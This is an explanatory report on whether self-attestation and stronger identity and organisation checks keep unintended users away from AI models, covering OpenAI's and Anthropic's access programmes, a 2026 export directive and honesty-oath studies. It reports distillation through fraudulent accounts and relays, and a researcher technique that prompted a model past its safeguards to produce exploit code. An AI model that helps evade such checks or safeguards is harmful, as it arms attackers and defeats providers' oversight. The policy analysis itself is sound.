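# Can self-attestation gates keep capable AI models away from unintended users?

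## What is an access gate, and whom is it meant to keep out?

An access gate is any check that a person must pass before using an AI model or one of its capabilities. Companies put gates in front of their models for legal, commercial and safety reasons. Some want to admit only adults, some only people in certain countries, and some only software developers or specialists whom they have vetted. Many gates rely only on self-attestation, which means that the person states their age, location, job or purpose and nobody verifies it.

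A person signing up to build with a model might have to tick a box reading "I am over 18 and a developer". The rules behind such a box can be quite detailed. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which govern the programming interface to its Gemini models, limit use to people aged 18 or over, in an available region, who are building for professional or business purposes. They also forbid using the service to develop competing models. If a provider with terms like these relied on the box alone, it would know only that someone had claimed to be an adult developer.

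The provider would know that someone, or some script, had clicked, but it would have learned almost nothing about the person's age or job. It would have a contract, and so a ground for closing the account if the statement turned out to be false. It would also have the traces that any sign-up leaves, such as a network address and a device identifier, which probably carry more information than the tick does. In *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), the UK communications regulator Ofcom lists both self-declaration of age and contractual bans on children among the methods it does not consider capable of being highly effective. Self-declaration is still common. For example, Anthropic restricts its assistant Claude to adults, but Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that users report their own age.

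Gates that do more than ask users about themselves go by several names. Age assurance is any method of establishing age beyond asking, such as checking a document, estimating age from a face or inferring it from behaviour. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where firms gather information about who is using a service and for what purpose, to reduce financial crime, according to the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact. Tiered access means giving different users different models or safeguards according to what the provider has verified about them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, divides the components of such schemes into identity and authentication, controls on the model's capabilities, and monitoring. These distinctions are useful because people often confuse the components, and knowing who a user is does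 not limit what the model will do for them.

### Four kinds of unintended user

An unintended user is someone the provider means to exclude. The word covers people with very little in common.

A curious minor wants what everybody else at school is using. A fourteen-year-old can't get forged papers and usually doesn't need them, but does have time, and often a parent's phone or an older sibling willing to help. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) that some social media platforms had let under-16s repeat the same age check until it returned a result of 16 or over.

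An ordinary user in an unsupported country is an adult with a job, a real passport and money to spend, whom the provider would welcome as a customer if they lived elsewhere. This person will pass a check of age or identity because they have only their location to hide. Sometimes the rule restricts access by nationality instead. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal* that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled both for everyone. According to Fortune (2026), the ban applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, and global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later. A provider that knows its users' locations but not their nationalities cannot apply such an order to foreign nationals alone.

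Competitors have engineers and a budget, and they need a large volume of outputs for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The laboratories used relays, which are servers that forward many people's requests through pooled accounts so that the provider cannot see the real users.

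The fourth kind of unintended user is the malicious actor, who wants the model's help in doing harm and may have anything from one person's laptop to the resources of a state. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, proposes restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted uses. A malicious actor may meet every condition in the terms except the one about purpose, as would an adult developer in an approved country who wants to break into a hospital's network. The harm to minors grows roughly with how many get in, whereas a single malicious actor may be enough to do the harm. A gate that stops 95 in 100 could therefore be good enough for minors but inadequate against malicious actors.

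### What a false answer costs

Gates can be ranked by what a person must spend or risk to give a false answer. In the table, a document-and-selfie check compares a government photo ID with a live image of the person, and a hardware-bound credential is a login tied to a physical device.

| Gate | What a false answer takes | What the gate establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | One click | That someone accepted the terms | Age, identity, location, affiliation, purpose |
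| Typed birth date | A little arithmetic | That someone typed an adult's date | The same five facts |
| Phone number | A number that can receive a code | Control of the number, with a hint of location | Age, identity, affiliation, purpose |
| Payment card | A usable card, and a trail at the bank | Control of an account and its billing country; sometimes age | Who is typing, affiliation, purpose |
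| Document-and-selfie check | A good forgery, or a helper with real papers | Identity and age, often nationality | Present location, affiliation, purpose |
| Organisation vetting | A convincing sham, or a place inside a real organisation | Affiliation, and a declared purpose that someone has examined | Which member is using the account, and for what |
| In-person or hardware-bound credential | Deceiving an official face to face, or obtaining the device | Identity, if issued in person; possession of the device at each login | Affiliation, purpose |

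The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar ranking. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set three levels of assurance for identity proofing, the process in which an applicant supplies evidence of who they are. At level 1, under NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, an applicant can show that a piece of evidence is theirs by returning a code sent to a validated address, or by reporting the amount of a tiny payment into their account. Level 2 requires stronger evidence and allows several methods, including an automated comparison between a live face and the document. At level 3, the applicant attends in person or at a supervised kiosk. The service takes a biometric sample, checks its source for putty or glue, and issues or enrols the first login credential during that visit. Even level 1 requires a government identifier and a check of the applicant's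 details against a credible source, so a text message to a phone does not meet it alone.

Small differences in a gate change what it establishes about a user. Ofcom accepts credit cards as evidence of age but rejects debit cards, because a person can be under 18 and have a debit card. It also accepts age checks through a mobile network operator, which use what the operator knows about its customer, whereas a code sent to the same phone shows only that somebody is holding it. Facial age estimation doesn't fit the ranking well, since it gives an approximate age and no identity. Even so, Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that it was the most commonly offered method, available on 91% of the 32 services examined.

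The ranking also holds only if somebody does the checking properly, because an application form that nobody reads closely amounts to self-attestation. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most commonly exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations, and that it has since strengthened verification for these routes.

Nothing in the table establishes an applicant's purpose, which is the fact that matters most with a malicious actor. A provider can ask applicants for their intended use and evidence of responsible work, as BlueDot Impact suggests, and reject those whose accounts are inconsistent. But the provider learns only about their past and their stated plans this way, so it needs monitoring to find out whether they keep to those plans.

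### Where a gate can fail

Every access gate starts with a user's claim. Stronger gates also require evidence, link that evidence to a person, and record the result in an account that the person keeps using. Each of these four steps can fail separately, and NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives examples of failures in the first three.

The claim may be false. NIST's example is someone who claims to live in a state to collect a benefit reserved for its residents; the remedy is to check the claim against an authoritative source or to restrict traffic by geography. An age estimate can also be wrong, since a child can show their real face and still be classified as an adult. If a check wrongly passes a child one time in ten, a child who makes five independent attempts has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing at least once. Attempts with the same face are not independent, so the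 true figure will differ, but allowing more retries can't lower the child's chance of passing.

The evidence may also be forged, such as a fake driving licence, a deepfake video fed to the camera, or a "synthetic" identity assembled for a person who does not exist. Services respond by inspecting security features and verifying digital signatures.

Someone can present genuine identity documents that belong to another person. NIST describes a victim who hands theirs to an attacker posing as a prospective employer. Comparing a live face with the document catches many people who use a stolen passport. It is much less effective against a helper who takes the check in person, whether for money, as a favour or because they misunderstand the situation.

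The last failure occurs after enrolment, when an honest person who opened a genuine account shares it, sells it or loses it to a thief. NIST's list deals with threats at enrolment, so it doesn't cover this failure. A relay can exploit it by having the account holder meet the gate's requirements and then letting strangers use the account. Repeated checks, monitoring and hardware-bound credentials help, though an owner who wants to share the account can hand over the device too. Better document scanning doesn't prevent resale, and it may make resale more attractive by making other ways past the gate harder.

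### Leakage, false rejection and displacement

Three measures describe how well a gate works. The leakage rate is the share of unintended users who try to pass and succeed. The false rejection rate is the share of intended users whom the gate turns away. Displacement occurs when excluded users switch to another service or route instead of giving up.

Suppose that 1,000 minors and 9,000 adults try to use an adults-only AI service. The gate admits 200 of the minors, a leakage rate of 20%. It turns away 450 of the adults, a false rejection rate of 5%. Of the 800 minors it stops, 500 go to a rival service with no gate and 300 give up. The provider can truthfully report that it stopped 80% of minors, yet 700 of the 1,000 are still using an AI model. Of the people the gate turned away, 36% were adults the provider wanted as customers.

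Suppose the provider then finds the 200 minors who got in and closes their accounts, they open new ones, and this happens three times. The provider has closed 600 accounts, but the same 200 minors still have access. The leakage rate can't be calculated from the number of closures, because that number leaves out both the people who tried to get in and the people nobody caught. The false rejection rate can't be calculated from it either, because it doesn't separate mistaken closures from correct ones or include adults who never got an account. It also doesn't show where anyone went afterwards.

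Displacement on the scale of the example is realistic. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked individuals' browsing as US access restrictions on adult sites took effect. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites, 50 were on sites that never restricted access, 30 continued through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, 10 moved to noncompliant sites and 10 disappeared. So only a fifth of the 50 hours on sites that restricted access went away. The figures count hours across users of all ages, so they are not a leakage rate for minors. *Age verification and public adaptation*, a study of search behaviour, also suggests displacement. Over three months, searches for a major noncompliant site rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. In the UK, Ofcom judged that age checks on pornography work on individual services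 but not yet across the sector, because users move elsewhere.

False rejections leave less evidence. Anthropic now blocks people whom an app store has identified as under 18, and its help page, *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, addresses cases where the recorded age is wrong. An adult who is wrongly blocked may complain or just leave. Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed age checks in the second half of 2025 across the 32 services in its count, but only six could supply figures on successful appeals. On average, 57.8% of those who completed a check were judged old enough. The rest included both children and adults who looked too young, but nobody reported how many of each.

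Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 of those decisions after 52,000 appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million and reversed 42,000 after 398,000 appeals, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). This almost eightfold rise could reflect more rule-breaking, better detection or the same people coming back. One relay network that Anthropic found was running over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing those it lost. The late-2025 total also combines every kind of violation, from harmful use to living in an unsupported country. A share of revenue at least shows proportion. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the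 first nine months of 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported from the company's stock-market filing, but that figure also covers all kinds of rule-breaking.

Australia has published both the number of accounts restricted under its minimum age of 16 for social media and the share of children who still have accounts. When the policy took effect in December 2025, companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, published by the regulator, eSafety. Social Media Today quoted eSafety's warning that this was "not the number of users who have lost access". In March 2026, eSafety gathered data from children and families and found that the share of under-16s with a social media account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%.

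## What do AI developers check today?

AI companies still give ordinary customers a lot of access based on what those customers say about themselves. Anthropic, for instance, relies mainly on Claude's users to report their own age. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for evidence in narrower cases: when a developer wants certain advanced models, when an account comes up in an integrity check, and above all when somebody wants help with work that an attacker could also use, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

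The table lists the main programmes as of late 2026. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for security specialists, with a lower tier called Blue and a higher tier called Red. GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's model for the life sciences. Project Glasswing is a group of organisations Anthropic chose to receive Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Programme | Claim checked | Evidence required | What it unlocks | Date |
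|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Who answers for the account; for some products, that the business exists | Physical government ID, a selfie if requested, business records | Certain advanced models and features | April 2025 |
| Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Identity, adulthood, defensive purpose | ID check, paid plan, hardware security key, an undertaking about use | Fewer refusals of security work on several general models | February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber; Blue since August 2026 |
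| Daybreak Red | The organisation and its authorised security work | Separate approval, stronger verification, access controls | Specialised cyber models; fewer refusals on the strongest general models | August 2026 |
| GPT-Rosalind | Legitimate research, with internal safeguards | Application and institutional agreement | A life-sciences model | April 2026; worldwide from June |
| Claude regional rules | Location and ownership | Anthropic names no method | Any use of Claude | Ownership rule, September 2025 |
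| Claude identity verification | Identity, sometimes of a business | Physical photo ID, possibly a live selfie, registration details | "Certain capabilities", which Anthropic does not name | No start date given |
| Project Glasswing | Membership of a chosen organisation | Selection by Anthropic | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | April 2026 |

### One ID for a whole organisation

OpenAI began checking the IDs of its API customers in April 2025. Somebody at the organisation had to supply a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. Verification gave access to what OpenAI called its "most advanced models and capabilities", Singh reported in Business Standard. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately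 breaking its usage policies. It did not tell IT Brew which threats it had in mind, but Bloomberg had reported in January that people thought to be linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through the API.

The rules have since become stricter. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to a block. The identity document must be the physical original, not a scan, screenshot or digital licence. Some products also require a business check. The customer gives its legal name, address, registration or tax number and intended use, and OpenAI may compare these with official records. Staff can't manually override a result, so a wrongly rejected developer depends on whatever retry or appeal that process offers. A customer who fails keeps the access they already had.

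Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, called the original scheme a "baby step" and pointed out that it verified organisations, not individual users. Once one employee has shown a passport, anyone with the organisation's API key has the same access.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

In February 2026 OpenAI started using identity to decide how much a model would refuse. Its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex came with classifiers, which are automated filters that detect suspicious security work. These were likely to obstruct legitimate researchers too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone planning to patch the code or to attack it. Under the new programme, individuals who verified their identity would meet fewer obstacles. Teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join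 an invitation-only scheme.

In April, OpenAI added more tiers and announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without source code. At first, OpenAI limited the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

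OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example of how responses differed by access tier. When asked to write a demonstration attack for a published flaw, the default GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the attack but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, ran the attack against a live target. OpenAI had trained this preview mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the gate mostly controlled which requests the model would accept.

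In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and released GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. An individual who passes the Blue check therefore gains almost nothing on the riskiest work, so a false identity at that level would help an attacker little with it. It would still be of some use, because Blue removes the system-level filters that can block vulnerability discovery and malware analysis.

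OpenAI still requires individuals who want Blue to be 18 or over, have an eligible paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and codes sent by text message or email. They also need a physical security key whose login secret can't be copied to another device. This requirement began on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to comply. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the identity check runs through the verification company Persona and includes a government ID, KYC checks and signals such as the health of the user's device. The security key protects later logins, mainly against someone who has stolen or phished the owner's password.

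OpenAI has already found a technical fault in the verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people it should have turned away.

For Red, OpenAI mainly checks the organisation, and individuals can't apply. OpenAI may review an enterprise customer as a whole instead of checking each user's identity, and the customer's administrators then choose which employees get access. A freelance researcher applying for Blue must show a passport or similar document and buy a key, whereas an employee using a far more permissive model through Red may have done neither. OpenAI is trusting the employer to know its staff, which is reasonable for a bank with a security department but less so for a small firm that an attacker has set up or infiltrated. Approval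 for Red doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model that needs a separate approval and, for use through the API, a list of the network addresses the customer will connect from.

These stronger gates also use self-attestation. In May OpenAI let organisations attest that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing, instead of meeting the account security requirements for individuals. In August it listed "legal attestations" among its controls, alongside identity verification and monitoring. Customers may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell it or offer it to outsiders. For both rules, OpenAI relies on the customer's word at the start and on monitoring afterwards.

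### Verifying many users or choosing a few

OpenAI argues for verifying users because a defender and an attacker can send the same security request. A filter that sees only the request must therefore either hinder some defenders or help some attackers. OpenAI argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, so a provider that knows more about its users can safely refuse fewer of their requests. It wants to automate verification and apply "clear, objective criteria" because it does not think a company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI had also argued in February that many models with similar skills would soon be available, including some with open weights, which anyone could download and run. In that case, withholding its own models would slow defenders more than attackers.

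Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview more narrowly. In April about 40 organisations were getting access to the model, which the company considered too dangerous for wide release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. A provider with a few dozen customers can find out who each one is and talk to them about what they are doing. But such a short list leaves out most of the people who maintain and defend software, including those at hospitals and small companies that can't easily get an AI laboratory's attention.

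OpenAI's argument is stronger about defenders than about attackers. An identity check lets the provider connect misuse to a name and make it harder for the same person to return, but it can't reveal an attacker's purpose. This accountability may deter an employee who could lose their career more than it would deter a state agency that can supply new people.

In practice the two companies' arrangements have become more alike. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and kept Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners. OpenAI likewise keeps its specialised models for approved organisations. It says that approval is not automatic and that it considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which means judging who deserves the model, something OpenAI cannot do by checking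 documents.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those left out. These questions apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI. In its June announcements, Anthropic calls the Glasswing partners trusted but doesn't give the criteria for choosing them. OpenAI publishes the factors it considers but not how much each one counts.

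### Vetting biology laboratories

OpenAI has applied institutional vetting outside cybersecurity with GPT-Rosalind. It launched the model in April 2026 for vetted enterprise customers in the United States, including Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind for Life Sciences Research* reported that applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure environments. These conditions concern purpose and supervision much more than individual scientists' identities.

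By June, OpenAI had opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide, and those without an Enterprise account could use a workspace that OpenAI managed, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI now admits organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements and offers laboratories at US universities a separate plan with its own verification, according to its page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A subscription alone does not give access to GPT-Rosalind. Organisations that want only the general models for biology can apply to a different tier, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, by giving details of themselves and their proposed uses.

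### Anthropic's checks on owners and individuals

Anthropic's regional rules depend on who owns the customer, which a passport cannot establish. Companies from restricted regions such as China had been reaching Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban in September 2025 to organisations that, wherever they operate, are controlled by companies in those regions. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region.

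Anthropic did not say in the announcement how it would establish ownership. Suppose a Shanghai firm owns a start-up in Singapore through a holding company. The start-up's address, payment card and director's passport could all be genuine and Singaporean. To apply the rule, Anthropic would have to trace the shareholders or rely on what the start-up says about them. The rule still gives Anthropic grounds to close the account if it learns of the Shanghai firm's ownership some other way.

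Anthropic checks the identity documents of only some individual Claude users. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company is introducing these checks "for a few use cases" and that a user may meet one when opening certain capabilities, during a routine integrity check, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The user needs a physical government photo ID and may also need to take a live selfie. Someone verifying for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Users who aren't prompted don't have to show anything, so we can infer little from the existence of the check about how many of Claude's users Anthropic can identify.

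Persona also runs the process for Anthropic. It holds the images, and Anthropic sets the rules for their use. A weakness in Persona's methods could affect both companies' gates. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries. It allows several attempts because many failures come from a blurred photograph or poor light.

### The order to cut off foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to the models. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It withdrew both models from everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify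 nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

More time would have helped only partly, because Anthropic accepts driving licences for its document-and-selfie check, and these usually don't show citizenship. Even if Anthropic had verified every user, it might not have known the nationality of many of them.

The order was also hard to apply to business customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that people also reach a model through their employers' internal tools, coding environments and automated agents. The provider may then see which company's API key a request used, but not which employee started it. The order could apply to a foreign employee even in an American office, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the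 country as an export. Applying it would have required Anthropic's customers to sort their staff by nationality and either pass the result along or block some employees.

The government was concerned about Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, excluding foreign nationals from Fable 5 would have done little to limit what they could do, since the other models stayed available. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

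Access came back in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations "and their foreign national employees", as well as to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government had replaced a test that Anthropic could not apply with a list, which a provider can easily check customers against. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

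On 30 June the department lifted the controls altogether. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the department's letter removed the licence requirement for both models, "including deemed export", so sharing them with foreign nationals inside the US no longer needed a licence either. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

None of the published terms of the settlement required a new identity check. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government early access for testing, faster sharing of information about misuse, resources for joint research, and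 work on a common industry standard. Its technical remedy was a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. If a new order again restricted access by nationality, those commitments would not help Anthropic identify which users it covered.

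## Does asking people to attest change who gets in?

A self-attestation can't stop anyone who is willing to lie. It can still change who gets in if some unintended users don't know the rule, dislike making false statements, or worry about what the provider could do to them later. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from studies of software licences, tax forms and insurance claims rather than AI.

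### Do people notice the rule?

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to the consumer-law blogger Sovern. They spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that an average adult would need 15 to 17 minutes to read, and 93% agreed to them. 98% of participants missed clauses about sharing users' data with the US National Security Agency and handing over a first-born child as payment.

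Real customers read even less than students in an experiment, who have little reason to read carefully. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler) used similar data and found that displaying the licence more prominently made little difference. Shoppers who read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

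If an AI company states an eligibility rule only in its terms of service, almost nobody will read it. A sentence beside the tick-box, such as "I am over 18 and a developer", would probably inform many more people because it takes two seconds to read, although none of these studies tested a statement that short. It would only keep out people who would have stayed out had they known the rule, such as a hobbyist who assumed that a developer platform was open to everyone. It would not stop a laboratory that uses relays to get around a regional ban, because the laboratory already knows about the ban.

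### Do honesty statements make people more honest?

The largest of these experiments, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers. They then reported their earnings, knowing that 35% of the reported amount would go to the Red Cross as a "tax", so anyone who under-reported kept more money. One group saw no oath, while the others could tick a box beside an oath or retype it.

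| Statement | Under-reported their earnings | Reported earning nothing | Average share of earnings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 31.3% | 9.4% | 82.3% |
| "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study" | 27.5% | 8.4% | 85.0% |
| The most effective oath, which named the earnings report itself | 18.5% | 4.8% | 89.7% |

The plain declaration in the second row is the closest to a sign-up attestation, and its effect was not statistically significant. Ten of the 21 oaths did significantly better than no oath. The oaths raised the share of earnings people reported by an average of 3.9 percentage points, or 0.09 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis of 124 results estimated the effect of such pledges at 0.27 standard deviations, but correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings, reduced this to as little as 0.14.

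Naming the exact behaviour in an oath may matter more than making the oath solemn. Swearing "upon my honor" did no better than the plain declaration, whereas naming the behaviour seemed to help. If so, a provider should prefer "I will not use outputs to train a competing model" to "I accept the terms". This evidence is suggestive at best, because no oath reliably beat the plain declaration once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. On average, retyping an oath was no better than ticking a box, but with the most effective oath, retyping added 12.6 points and ticking added only 5.0.

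*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven studies with 7,566 people in the UK, the US and Mexico, in which an oath cut the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth. The oath had less effect when participants also felt committed to another person who would gain from the lie. Many people who lie to get through an access gate are in that position, such as an engineer whose employer wants a rival's model copied. Field studies of oaths against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud have had mixed or null results.

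One well-known refinement, having people sign a form at the top instead of the bottom, failed to replicate. A 2012 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reported that it made people more honest, based on two laboratory experiments with 161 people in total and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Governments put time and money into applying the finding. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, then ran six studies with 5,794 people and found no effect. All five original authors worked on the 2020 paper. It also reported that, before the insurance experiment began, the cars in one group had averaged about 75,000 miles and those in the other about 60,000, a difference that random assignment should have prevented.

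The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, according to a note by Nina Mazar, one of its authors, on the website Many Co-Authors. Mazar and her co-author Dan Ariely also contributed to the 21-oath experiment, but that study was preregistered and its data are public. The result from Kristal and colleagues means that a provider shouldn't expect anything from moving its tick-box to the top of the form. It doesn't show that signing is useless, because they compared two positions for a signature.

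### Would this work on someone with a reason to lie?

Participants in the oath experiment had very little to gain by lying. They earned 49 pence on average, so reporting no earnings saved them about 17 pence. Over two-thirds told the truth without any oath, and Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* pointed out that the improvement came from changing the behaviour of a minority. An adult in an unsupported country who needs a model for work stands to gain far more. Someone planning to break into a hospital's network has already decided to do something much worse than make a false attestation.

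However, oaths worked about as well on participants who scored low on a questionnaire about honesty and humility as on those who scored high, so they don't only affect people who would have told the truth anyway. But scoring low on a personality scale isn't the same as having a strong motive to lie, and nobody in the experiment had a strong motive.

An access gate also differs from the experiment by requiring people to tick the box, which probably weakens the promise by making it more a condition of entry than a commitment. In the experiment, participants could carry on without ticking it, and about 2% did. Zickfeld and colleagues made the oath optional since earlier work suggested that oaths succeed partly because people take them voluntarily.

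The figures for the group without an oath are in some ways the most encouraging for a provider, because they suggest that just asking a question will stop many people who have little at stake. A casual visitor who has to claim to be a biologist may well close the page. How many people leave presumably depends on how much they want access, so a typed birth date is weak protection against a teenager whose friends all use the service.

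### What can a provider do with a false statement?

Attestation is easier to defend as a way to help the provider after a user has gained access. Someone who ticked a box saying they would not train a competing model can't easily claim later that they thought it was allowed, and in court the false statement is evidence that they knew the rule. Attestation also costs almost nothing and makes careless users pause. Companies with lawyers and auditors may refuse to make a written statement they know is false, even if nobody would check it.

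In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them came with terms. They note that US courts treat such terms as contracts, even though very few users read them. An attestation can therefore be legally binding without informing anyone. It can also benefit a provider without keeping anyone out, since nearly all the terms in the study let the provider demand compensation from a user who breaks a promise about copyright, even unknowingly.

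The legal threat is weaker than the terms make it look. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up a model) or most outputs. Some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect. The terms also bind only the people who agreed to them, so they don't bind a competitor that trains on outputs a user posted online, or a relay's customers, who may never have seen the provider's terms.

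As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order. They thought there were suitable cases. The licences of open image generators almost universally prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, but many people have used the models to do so. The San Francisco City Attorney eventually sued the operators of several websites used to make such images under California's business code, which didn't require anyone to have accepted a model's terms.

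These doubts matter less when the provider runs the model on its own servers, because it can close an account without going to court. But closures did little to deter the relay network described earlier, whose operators replaced the accounts they lost. Attestation also doesn't help the provider find the accounts it should close, since the provider sees the same ticked box whether or not the user told the truth.

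How much a ban deters users depends on what they would lose. Suppose a replacement account costs a relay $10 and the provider closes a quarter of the relay's accounts each month. Bans then add $2.50 a month to the cost of each account, which the relay can pass on to its customers. A software firm that has built its product on the same model could lose its business if it were banned. The threat is therefore strongest against users with a reputation to protect, who were already the least likely to lie.

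### Weights released for research only

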